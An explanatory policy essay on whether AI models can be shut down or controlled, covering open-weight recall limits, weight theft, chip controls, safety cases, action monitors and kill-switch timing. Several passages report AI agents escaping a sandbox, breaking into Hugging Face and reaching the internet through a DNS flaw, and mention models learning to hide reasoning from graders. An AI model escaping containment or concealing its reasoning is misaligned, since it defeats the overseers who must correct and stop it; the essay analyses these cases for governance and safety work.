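The device people picture when they hear "kill switch" was the rarest of the five. The database behind the 80 percent figure lists things that went wrong, so it probably omits cases where a company quietly stopped a system before it hurt anyone. The true share of dangerous episodes that somebody stops could be much higher than 20 percent.

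Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in each incident. He found none in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means to stop the system but did not use them. He judged that in another 506, a stop was technically available but nobody had the legal authority to require it, and that in the remaining 126, the technology to stop the system did not exist.

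This last division is the least reliable part of the study. The two language models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez has no comparable figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap. He checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the classification of five. He had also instructed the models to treat deepfakes and other fabricated content as legal gaps, even though no one can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave that difficulty more weight would reclassify many of the 506 as technical gaps.

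The figure also varies sharply by kind of system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was legal for 87 percent of the systems that did not act on their own, but for only 14 percent of the agents. For physical harms, it was legal in 20 percent of cases. Eighteen of the technical gaps involved chatbots and similar systems whose conversations led to physical harm, mostly self-harm or harm from bad medical advice. In such cases, a person or program would have had to recognise one dangerous conversation in time and end it, but would not have needed to shut down the whole model.

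Agents were stopped in 32 percent of incidents, compared with 18 percent for systems that did not act on their own. Perez reports this cautiously, because the models agreed less about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it. Most of his agents were also unlike the software agents that broke into Hugging Face. Of the 30 agents for which the technology to stop them was missing, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software.

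## Shutting down copies the developer does not control

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours of the government's order because it and its cloud partners ran the model on machines they controlled. Larkfield offers its model for download, so withdrawing it would require stopping machines that belong to other people, most of whom Larkfield couldn't identify.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

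Larkfield cannot recall its model the way a carmaker recalls faulty cars, each of which is a single object with a registered owner. The student who downloaded the model can make exact copies of the file, and nobody keeps a list of them, so taking away one copy would leave the others working. The program that runs the model never has to contact Larkfield, so the model would keep working without an internet connection, or after Larkfield had gone bankrupt.

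Larkfield could train the model to stop answering whenever it receives a secret phrase. But somebody would have to enter the phrase into each copy, and an owner who learned about this behaviour could remove it by fine-tuning, just as they could remove a trained refusal.

Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's models. After OpenAI updated its hosted GPT-4o model in April 2025, outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. At that rate, a fault discovered after a week would already be in about 700,000 downloads, though many would be repeat downloads by the same people. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it would help only the users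 who installed it.

Larkfield has more influence over some copies outside its own servers than over the student's, such as any that a cloud partner runs or that a customer has licensed for its own machines. It has less influence over weights it has published, and the least over stolen weights.

### Weights that a cloud partner runs

A contract is usually enough to stop a cloud partner's copy, and Amazon cut off Fable 5 in June when Anthropic asked. But Anthropic says it had no such power over the models the Pentagon used on Amazon's cloud. Claude ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and Pentagon staff reached it through software made by Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon had deployed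 them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic had a strong reason to say this, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk and the government claimed that it could control how the military used Claude. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to set the kill switch aside, because the Pentagon would still be concerned that the model was unpredictable. Nobody outside the dispute seems to have tested Anthropic's claim, but it is plausible, since militaries isolate their classified networks.

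If the claim is true, a developer can be unable to shut down its model even when it has a business relationship with everyone who runs it. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies "controlled by a developer", so it might not have covered a copy like the Pentagon's.

The Pentagon could itself stop using Claude, and wanted to, but it had not quite finished six months after applying the label in early March. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed in September that 90 percent of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic. This was a planned replacement, and the Pentagon could presumably have moved faster in an emergency.

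### Weights licensed to a customer's own machines

The hospital might pay to run Larkfield's model on its own servers, so that patient records never leave the building. Larkfield would know who had the copy, and could end the licence and sue if the hospital kept using the model. That would be enough to make almost any hospital stop, but it might take months.

Larkfield could get a faster switch by requiring online activation. The software would need regular permission from Larkfield's server to keep running. If each permission lasted 24 hours, the hospital's copy would stop within 24 hours after Larkfield stopped granting permission. Shorter permissions would make the switch faster, but brief network failures would then be more likely to shut down a system that doctors were using. Online activation wouldn't work on an isolated military network.

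The activation check is part of the program that runs the model. A technician who can read the weights can load them into a different program that has no such check. To prevent this, Larkfield would have to keep the customer's copy unreadable or incomplete. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do so, mainly as intermediate steps before a full open release:

- **Hardware locking** ties the model to particular secure chips. Customers would need specialised equipment, which smaller organisations might not be able to afford.
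- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer calculate with encrypted weights, while only the developer can prepare inputs for them. Existing tools can handle models with tens of millions of weights, whereas the largest open models have trillions.
- **Split deployment** keeps part of the model on the developer's server, so the customer's part can't answer without it. The two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct a missing part if it is small.

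Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking and homomorphic encryption to be useful only in niche applications, if at all. Split deployment comes closest to an off switch, because Larkfield could stop every copy by turning off its own server. But nobody yet knows how much of a large model the developer would have to hold back to make the rest useless to an attacker.

### Openly released weights

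Larkfield could publish its weights under a licence it can revoke. A large company that had built a product on the model would probably obey, because its lawyers would insist. A criminal would ignore the licence, and Larkfield can't sue someone it can't identify. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, restrictions on use also often disappear when people upload altered versions of a model. Someone who downloads one of these versions may never learn that the restrictions existed.

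Larkfield can also delete the model from its own page on Hugging Face and ask the site to remove other people's copies. This would make the model harder to find, and many casual users wouldn't look further. But Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. A site can easily recognise an exact copy by comparing files, but this doesn't work for a copy that somebody has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. Researchers have developed ways to infer which model another descends from, but applying current methods to all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and merged models would still be hard to trace.

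Even finding and removing every copy on one site would leave the student's copy and those on other sites, some in countries where Larkfield's government has no influence. Removal therefore works best in the first hours after release, when few people have the file, but Larkfield is unlikely to have discovered a serious problem by then.

### Stolen weights

If someone steals the weights, Larkfield has no licence to revoke. If the thief posts them publicly, Larkfield can ask hosting sites to remove them, with a stronger legal claim than it would have for a model it had published itself. But anyone who downloaded the weights in the meantime will still have a copy. If the thief keeps them private, Larkfield may not know that a copy exists. A foreign intelligence service could run the model in its own data centre, beyond the reach of any contract or court order.

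Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that it becomes very hard to prevent the use of a powerful model's weights once malicious actors have them. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on preventing theft of the weights, which they rate as still taking significant effort to implement. Building models that run only on particular hardware would make stolen weights much less useful, but they rate this idea as not yet having a working prototype.

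### Who can run the largest open models

Whoever has a copy still needs a computer that can run it. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights at a time, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. That reduces the arithmetic, but the computer still has to store all of them. Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* therefore predicts that users will need clusters of chips with a lot of memory.

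Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimates that running K3 at a practical speed takes 12 to 16 Nvidia H200 chips, in a system costing 100 to 200 million yen (about $670,000 to $1.3 million at an assumed 150 yen to the dollar). The chip count is plausible because each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten would barely hold the weights.

This price would stop the student but not a large company, a government or a well-funded criminal group. Renting is also far cheaper than buying. At $4 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost about $1,500 a day, or about $11,000 for a week.

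If someone runs a copy on rented chips, the cloud company can stop it by closing the account, but first it has to learn which model the customer is running. An order for 16 chips is small and would attract little attention. A customer running K3 on them would probably not have triggered SB 1047's shutdown duty for cluster operators. The bill's threshold for covering a model was 10^26 operations, and 16 chips performing about 10^15 operations a second each would take roughly 200 years to reach it.

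Many people will use K3 through companies that host it and sell access. Each host can shut down its own service, and a government could order hosts in its jurisdiction to do so. Moonshot can ask hosts to shut down, but it can't switch off their servers.

Smaller models need much less hardware. In the same format as K3, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. K3 itself will become easier to run as chips improve and people find ways to compress it. Volunteers posted compressed versions soon after K3's release, though Raymond still considered them too large for a typical PC.

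### What data centres and chips could do

Because large models need so much hardware, some researchers want governments to control dangerous copies through the machines that run them. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list measures that would let governments halt dangerous AI activities, and grade how ready the technology is. "High" means that no technical obstacle stands in the way, "medium" that the measure would take significant work, and "low" that it lacks even a working prototype. These are the grades from July 2025 for the measures that matter most to a copy outside its developer's control:

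| Proposed measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|
| Track chips from factory to buyer | High |
| Inspect data centres and monitor them continuously | High |
| Restrict or switch off chips at the data centre | High |
| Concentrate AI chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Build chips that report their location | Low |
| Build chips that enforce rules on their use | Low |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low |

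A high grade doesn't mean that anyone has put the measure in place. Data centre operators can already cut off a customer or turn off a machine. Under the proposals, a government would also know where the chips are, be able to find out what they are being used for, and have the authority to order a stop. Barnett and colleagues wrote that international tracking of AI hardware "should begin soon", and warned that delay would make it harder.

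Controls built into chips are further from practical use. A chip would have to distinguish Larkfield's model from other programs doing much the same arithmetic, and fine-tuning would change the numbers used to identify the model. A cruder switch could turn off the whole chip, but that would also stop everything else its owner was using it for. Neither would work on chips people already own that lack the feature. Every major chipmaker would also have to take part, or users could move to chips without a switch. Business Standard reports that Chinese developers increasingly adapt their models to Chinese chips, so a mechanism required only in American chips would miss some of the largest open models.

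Barnett and colleagues think a system running only in data centres would be fairly simple to shut down in an emergency, but they are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread widely across personal computers. As last resorts, they suggest researching measures such as turning off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and attacking computers with cyber weapons. Any of these would also stop hospital equipment, so they would make sense only against a model doing even greater damage.

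### Whether a shutdown duty would end open release

Developers can't switch off downloaded copies, so the AI Alliance feared that SB 1047's shutdown requirement would end open release of the most powerful models. It thought the bill seemed intended to "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level".

The Alliance was right that a shutdown duty covering every copy would in effect ban open release of covered models. Larkfield couldn't meet that duty with licences, takedown requests or any technology available today, so its only lawful choice would be not to publish. Lawmakers who want a ban should say so openly.

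The argument doesn't apply to a duty limited to copies the developer controls. The Alliance itself had asked for developers' obligations to cover only what they control, and California's legislators later limited the shutdown duty this way. Larkfield could then publish its weights and still meet that duty, as long as it could shut down its hosted service.

But this solution leaves the most widely copied models without a shutdown switch. It also makes the switch on Larkfield's own servers less useful, because an attacker could continue with a downloaded copy if Larkfield shut down the hosted version during an attack. A company could even narrow its shutdown obligation by giving its model away.

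This is a weakness, but extending the duty to all copies wouldn't fix it, because nobody knows how to build a switch that would shut them all down. Lawmakers can only decide whether developers may publish a model that nobody will be able to stop. SB 1047 addressed that question in its misuse rules, which prohibited release if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Under those rules, Larkfield would have had to count the lack of a switch among the risks of publishing.

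A ban would also affect only companies within the lawmakers' jurisdiction. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 comes close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If California had stopped its companies from publishing similar models, people there could still have downloaded K3, unless a government also tried to block foreign models.

### Releasing in stages, later, or now

A developer that wants to publish a powerful model can open access gradually, wait, or publish at once and accept the risk. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that the choice should depend on the model's capabilities, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly sorts models into those that developers can publish freely, those that need a restricted or staged release, and those they should hold back.

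In a staged release, Larkfield would first offer only the hosted model, watch how people misused it, and repair or withdraw it if necessary. It could also let selected customers fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues note that a developer would usually want to leave the training data unrestricted during such a trial, to see what people would do with the weights if they were published.

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in this way in August 2026. Approved security partners tested it in controlled settings before the company widened access, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account is not independent, because it comes from the framework that Z.AI helped write. Moonshot also offered K3 as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but only 11 days earlier and after it had already promised to publish them, which left it little time to act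 on any problems found during that period.

Staged release seems to have been uncommon in 2025, or at least seldom documented. Casper and colleagues found no mention of it in the documentation of ten of that year's most-downloaded open models. Publishing the weights is irreversible, however carefully Larkfield manages the earlier stages. Giving them only to approved users reduces the number of people who might leak them, but a single leak would be enough to make them public.

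Delaying a model's release can make it safer, even if the model doesn't change. If K3 can find flaws in hospital software, for example, programmers could use a hosted version to fix them before attackers get the weights. The framework therefore recommends judging a model partly by how well society can withstand its misuse at the time of release. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

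The benefit of delaying a release depends on what rivals and defenders do in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If Larkfield waits a year, a rival may publish an equally capable model first, in which case the delay would prevent less harm and Larkfield's eventual release would add less danger. Waiting also achieves little if defenders don't use the year to prepare, whether or not a rival publishes first.

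Developers that publish at once accept the risk for the sake of benefits that a hosted model can't fully provide. Defenders of open weights make several claims:

- Hospitals and other organisations can process sensitive data on their own machines, even without an internet connection.
- Researchers can examine a model's internal workings and check its developer's claims about safety.
- Security teams can adapt a model to protect their own networks without depending on a few suppliers.
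- Small companies, and speakers of languages that large developers neglect, can build on a model they could never have afforded to train.

These benefits are real, though nobody has measured them well enough to weigh them against a rare catastrophe. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available. The AI Alliance cited more than a million downloads of Meta's Llama 3 and over 600 derivatives, but these figures measure demand for the model rather than how much good people did with it. About 50 companies, including OpenAI and Google, have signed a letter urging the U.S. government not to place sweeping restrictions on open weights. Nvidia's chief executive supports the campaign, and his company sells the chips people need to run open-weight models.

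Some users also value open weights because nobody can take them away. Companies that had started using Fable 5 lost access to it in one evening because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government. A hospital running K3 on its own servers would have kept its model through a similar dispute, but so would a criminal doing the same. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models, calls safe open-weight models public goods but accepts that release is irreversible. It proposes staged releases, support for defenders, and research into whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence before they publish.

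## What a developer can promise instead

Larkfield can't honestly promise that nobody will ever misuse its model, or that it could stop the copy on the student's laptop. It can make narrower promises and be held to them if each one states what Larkfield will do, or how often it may fail, and under what conditions. Amer and colleagues want anyone who proposes a safeguard to explain exactly what they are assuring, what downsides the restriction might have, and who has the authority to question and repair the system.

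### How a court would judge reasonable care

Reasonable care is the easiest promise to make, because people and companies in California generally owe it already. Suppose a criminal uses Larkfield's model to attack a water company, and one of the water company's customers falls ill and sues Larkfield. She would have to show that Larkfield owed her a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused her illness.

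American judges have a rough formula for deciding whether someone was careless. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose a better filter would have cost Larkfield $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 million attack by one percentage point. It would have prevented $5 million of damage a year on average, so Larkfield should have installed it. But in practice nobody knows how much a filter would reduce the chance of an attack. Each side would hire experts to argue about the figure after an attack, when the risk looks obvious.

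Doing what other developers do would help Larkfield's defence, but it wouldn't settle the case. In 1932 an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few other tug companies supplied radios either, but the court thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Larkfield's best argument might be that the criminal caused the illness. When a stranger's deliberate crime follows a company's carelessness, courts often rule that the carelessness did not legally cause the injury, but they are less willing to do so if the company could have foreseen the crime. Thousands of open-weight models altered to remove their refusals are already in circulation, so Larkfield would have difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen someone doing the same to its downloadable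 model.

The jury would also see Larkfield's test records, its emails and anything it had published about its precautions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks covered by California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. A plaintiff's lawyer could ask whether the staff had done each thing such a document describes.

A court checks all this only after somebody is hurt, but an auditor can check it earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. SB 53, which is in force, requires the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorsed two more bills that California's legislature had passed and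 sent to the governor. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. As Lehane describes them, the bills cover who may do this work, and neither would require Larkfield to be audited or assessed.

To keep this promise, Larkfield has to pay for staff time, record-keeping and insurance as well as the precautions themselves. The promise also leaves some victims without compensation. If Larkfield was careful and the attack succeeded anyway, the woman who fell ill would lose her case.

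### A failure rate with its conditions attached

A developer who inspects a model's text can't exactly enforce a ban on text with a certain meaning or effect. Amer and colleagues would rewrite such a ban as a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary, and add who reviews the mistakes. For requests about chemical and biological weapons sent to its hosted model, Larkfield could promise that outside experts with ordinary accounts would find a high-risk jailbreak in no more than one in 40,000 attempts, and that it would block the subject entirely if a test exceeded that rate.

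The developer has to specify which adversary the promise covers, because a safeguard that works well against one can fail completely against another. Ansari sorts adversaries by three levels of capability and four roles: the developer, the deployer, the end user, and the person who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. Larkfield's promise covers a skilled end user, but not a deployer who conceals which model is running or someone who fine-tunes the downloaded weights, which removes the safeguards inside the model.

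Larkfield also has to avoid promising more than its test can support. The best published result, Anthropic's, is one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but the true rate could be higher. If it were one in 42,000, testers would expect to find 4.7 such jailbreaks in that many attempts, and would still find one or none about 5 percent of the time. A developer with this result could therefore claim with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about one in 42,000, assuming attempts are independent.

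Stricter promises quickly become expensive. To claim one in a million with the same confidence, Larkfield would need three million attempts without a single success. At the pace of Anthropic's testers, that would take about 26,000 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $2.6 million, compared with about $174,000 for the smaller test. Larkfield would have to test again whenever it made an important change to the model or the filters.

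A customer like the tax firm can't check such a figure, but an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute can if Larkfield gives it access. Even a well-measured rate applies only to the kind of use tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. A rate measured on those tests would have given little warning of the failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access.

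Larkfield should also state how many harmless requests it will block, since otherwise it could keep its promise by refusing everything. Amer and colleagues add that a refusal can itself be dangerous, because it may withhold a warning or a remedy. For example, a hospital pharmacist who asks how to treat nerve agent exposure needs an answer quickly.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Aviation regulators have for decades approved aircraft on the basis of tolerated failure rates. American and European rules for large airliners require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. The rules also require that no single failure be able to destroy the aircraft.

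Aircraft engineers measure how often parts fail and calculate how often they would fail together. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can't rely on test flights alone, because showing with 95 percent confidence that disasters happen less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years for one plane.

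The calculation depends on the parts failing independently, but Larkfield's filters often miss the same requests. Attackers make this worse by searching for a request that gets past every layer. Wear and bad weather endanger an aircraft too, but nobody aims them at its weakest point. A jailbreak can also spread to thousands of people within a day, whereas a cracked part endangers only the aircraft it is in, though inspectors may find the same crack in others.

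Even in aviation, the one-in-a-billion figure doesn't apply directly to software. Engineers have no accepted way of calculating how often a program will fail, so regulators examine how its developers specified, wrote and tested it, most strictly where a fault could bring the aircraft down. This precedent doesn't fit Larkfield well either, because in the most critical software, engineers must be able to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, and nobody can do this for a weight in a language model.

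Regulators also approve an aircraft for particular weights, speeds and altitudes, and an airline needs new approval to change the design. But people use Larkfield's model for tasks nobody listed, and they modify downloaded copies without asking anyone. The two cases are more alike once the product is in use, because regulators can ground a fleet when a fault appears and Larkfield can withdraw its hosted model. However, nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies.

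### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy for a particular use in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

Suppose the hospital wants to use Larkfield's model to draft discharge letters. The main claim would be that this is acceptably safe at this hospital. Three narrower claims would support it:

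- a doctor corrects serious mistakes before a letter goes out;
- the model can't alter patient records;
- staff can write the letters themselves if the model is unavailable.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To test whether doctors catch mistakes, the hospital could plant errors in 200 drafts during a trial and count how many the doctors correct. If the doctors missed a third of the errors, the argument would fail at that point, even if the evidence for the other claims was strong. The case also wouldn't apply to deciding which emergency patient a doctor sees first, because a mistake there does harm before anyone reads a letter.

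On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

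According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which the training run can't proceed. The programs that score a model's answers shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning, since training on those scores could teach the model to hide what it is doing. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and that any of them could veto the run. Those in charge of the run would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident.

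These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model needs an argument about deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to the same organisation. A safety manager's veto has some value, but the people with vetoes work for a company that loses money when a release is late.

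Outside review is possible. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI examined a training mistake in which scoring programs had seen some models' step-by-step reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and noted that Anthropic had made the same mistake. The reviewer, who had discussed it with OpenAI's staff, offered to look at similar documents from other companies. This review was useful, but it depended on a company's willingness to have its work examined.

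Outsiders may also be unable to check when a new safety case is due. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's proposal that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

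According to thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. The blogger doubted that OpenAI's version of a safety case would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice. That seems fair, because a safety case is a written argument and critics can challenge its specific claims. It can still be wrong if everyone involved overlooked the same danger.

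OpenAI says its requirements slow releases. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August while it strengthened its safeguards, and had held back its largest planned run for longer. A small company that depends on a single product might not survive many such delays.

### Exact control over a short list of actions

Larkfield can come closest to a real guarantee by promising that a model connected to software will not take certain named actions, because a monitor that checks every action can enforce such a list exactly. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling an agent's actions at the system's boundary over screening the text that requests them.

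For the hospital, the list might forbid the model from deleting a patient's record, changing a prescription, or sending data outside the hospital's network. The hospital's engineers would put the monitor between the model and the records software, and give the model no password that would let it bypass the monitor. An auditor can check this promise better than any other promise about misuse, because the list is short and the monitor is ordinary code. She can read the code and try each forbidden action by every route she can find.

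A developer might still miss a route. OpenAI had a clear enough rule of this kind when it tried to keep a model in training off the live internet, but the barrier didn't cover every connection. In September 2026 the model got out through an error in the set-up of DNS, the service that turns website names into network addresses, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

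OpenAI now combines restricted sandboxes with virtual machines that separate a job from the underlying computer and barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that these measures took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research, with many jobs paused until engineers could move them to safer environments.

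The list also doesn't cover harm that the model causes through permitted actions. Larkfield's model could put the wrong dose in a discharge letter without deleting a record or contacting an outside server.

### A tested time to shut down

Larkfield could promise to withdraw its hosted model within a certain time, but it has to specify when that time begins. Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours in June, counting from the government's written order. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which introduced a new internal system in November 2026, gives a limit of 35 seconds from the decision to stop a job.

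The system gives every research job an identification number. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before producing any output. Once somebody cancels the permission, the job stops getting output after a short delay, even if its own code is faulty and keeps sending requests. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), the delay arises because the software stores each permission briefly to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, so the research stops rather than running unsupervised.

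Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers. The company has separate systems for taking down the models that customers use. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the 35-second shutdown time, and no figures on how often staff have used Control Room or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

The time before the decision can matter much more. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and expected staff to pause a job if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. With Control Room, the 35 seconds would be about 1 percent of a total of just over an hour.

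A real case in September went worse. Within 15 minutes, monitoring software flagged the model that had reached the internet, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the 30-minute rule applied to this run, as it probably did, staff missed the deadline by about two hours, a month after the company announced the rule. A faster switch would have helped little while staff were unsure whether to use it.

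Drills can expose this kind of confusion before it matters. OpenAI ran one by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring switched on. Business Today reports that the software raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to respond, but the engineers had already studied this incident, and a replay doesn't test whether tired staff would act on an alert at night.

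Larkfield could test its staff by sending a realistic false alert on an unannounced night and timing how long it takes for a spare copy of the model to stop answering on every route. An outside observer could do the timing. Twenty drills in a row within the limit would still leave a 95 percent upper bound of about 14 percent on the chance of missing the limit. To bring that bound below 5 percent, Larkfield would need 59 successful drills in a row, which would take nearly five years at one a month.

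Larkfield would also have to pay for the monitoring that produces the alerts. According to Help Net Security, this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Actually stopping the models is more expensive. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape.

### Who should carry which duty

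Larkfield makes all these promises, but it doesn't control everything that happens to its model. The hospital fine-tunes the model, the tax firm sells it inside another product, and a cloud company runs it.

Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself, and takes over the developer's duties, if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to the level at which SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned copy as a new model. Modifying a model for the hospital's discharge letters would take only a tiny fraction of this.

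The rule sensibly exempts small businesses that make harmless changes, but it also exempts removing a model's refusals, the low-compute change that does the most to enable misuse. To cover that change, lawmakers would have to judge a modification by its effect on the model's safeguards rather than by how much computing it took.

Another part of the EU AI Act does depend on how people use a system. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The Act lists emergency triage as high-risk, so if the hospital turned Larkfield's general assistant into a triage tool, it would take on those duties even if it hadn't changed the model's weights.

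For shutdown, each company could carry the duty that Perez proposes, to keep a means of stopping an agent wherever someone can halt it. Combined with the promises about misuse, his proposal would divide the work in Larkfield's case roughly like this:

| Party | To prevent misuse | To be able to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Larkfield) | Test the model and its likely modifications, publish failure rates, decide whether to release | The hosted model, on every route |
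| Modifier (the hospital, when it fine-tunes) | Repeat the safety tests after training | Its own version |
| Deployer (the tax firm) | Limit the model's subjects and tools, know its customers | Its product, and the passwords its agents hold |
| Host (the cloud company) | Know who rents its machines, act on reports of misuse | The machines and accounts that run the model |

Perez would also let officials order a stop at the infrastructure level in an emergency, such as on a cloud company's machines. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence they need. He expects some stops to fail anyway, so he wants fallbacks that don't rely on AI.

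Much of the technology for this is already in use. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 methods he rated for governing deployed models have a technical basis in commercial use today, though their reliability varies widely. The bigger risk may be that each company assumes another will act, as the passengers near Boston may have done when they walked past the escalator's stop button. Larkfield's contracts could reduce this risk by naming who acts first and whom they must call. Contracts can't bind the student, who modifies, deploys and hosts the model alone and has made no promise to anyone.

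### Whether impossibility is an excuse

Many critics conclude that lawmakers should regulate what people do with models, not the models themselves. Andrew Ng, opposing SB 1047, compared a model to an electric motor, which a manufacturer may put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, and the law doesn't require that guarantee, but it does regulate dialysis machines and punish bombers. Similarly, the law could regulate the hospital's triage tool and punish the intruder who robs the tax firm's customers.

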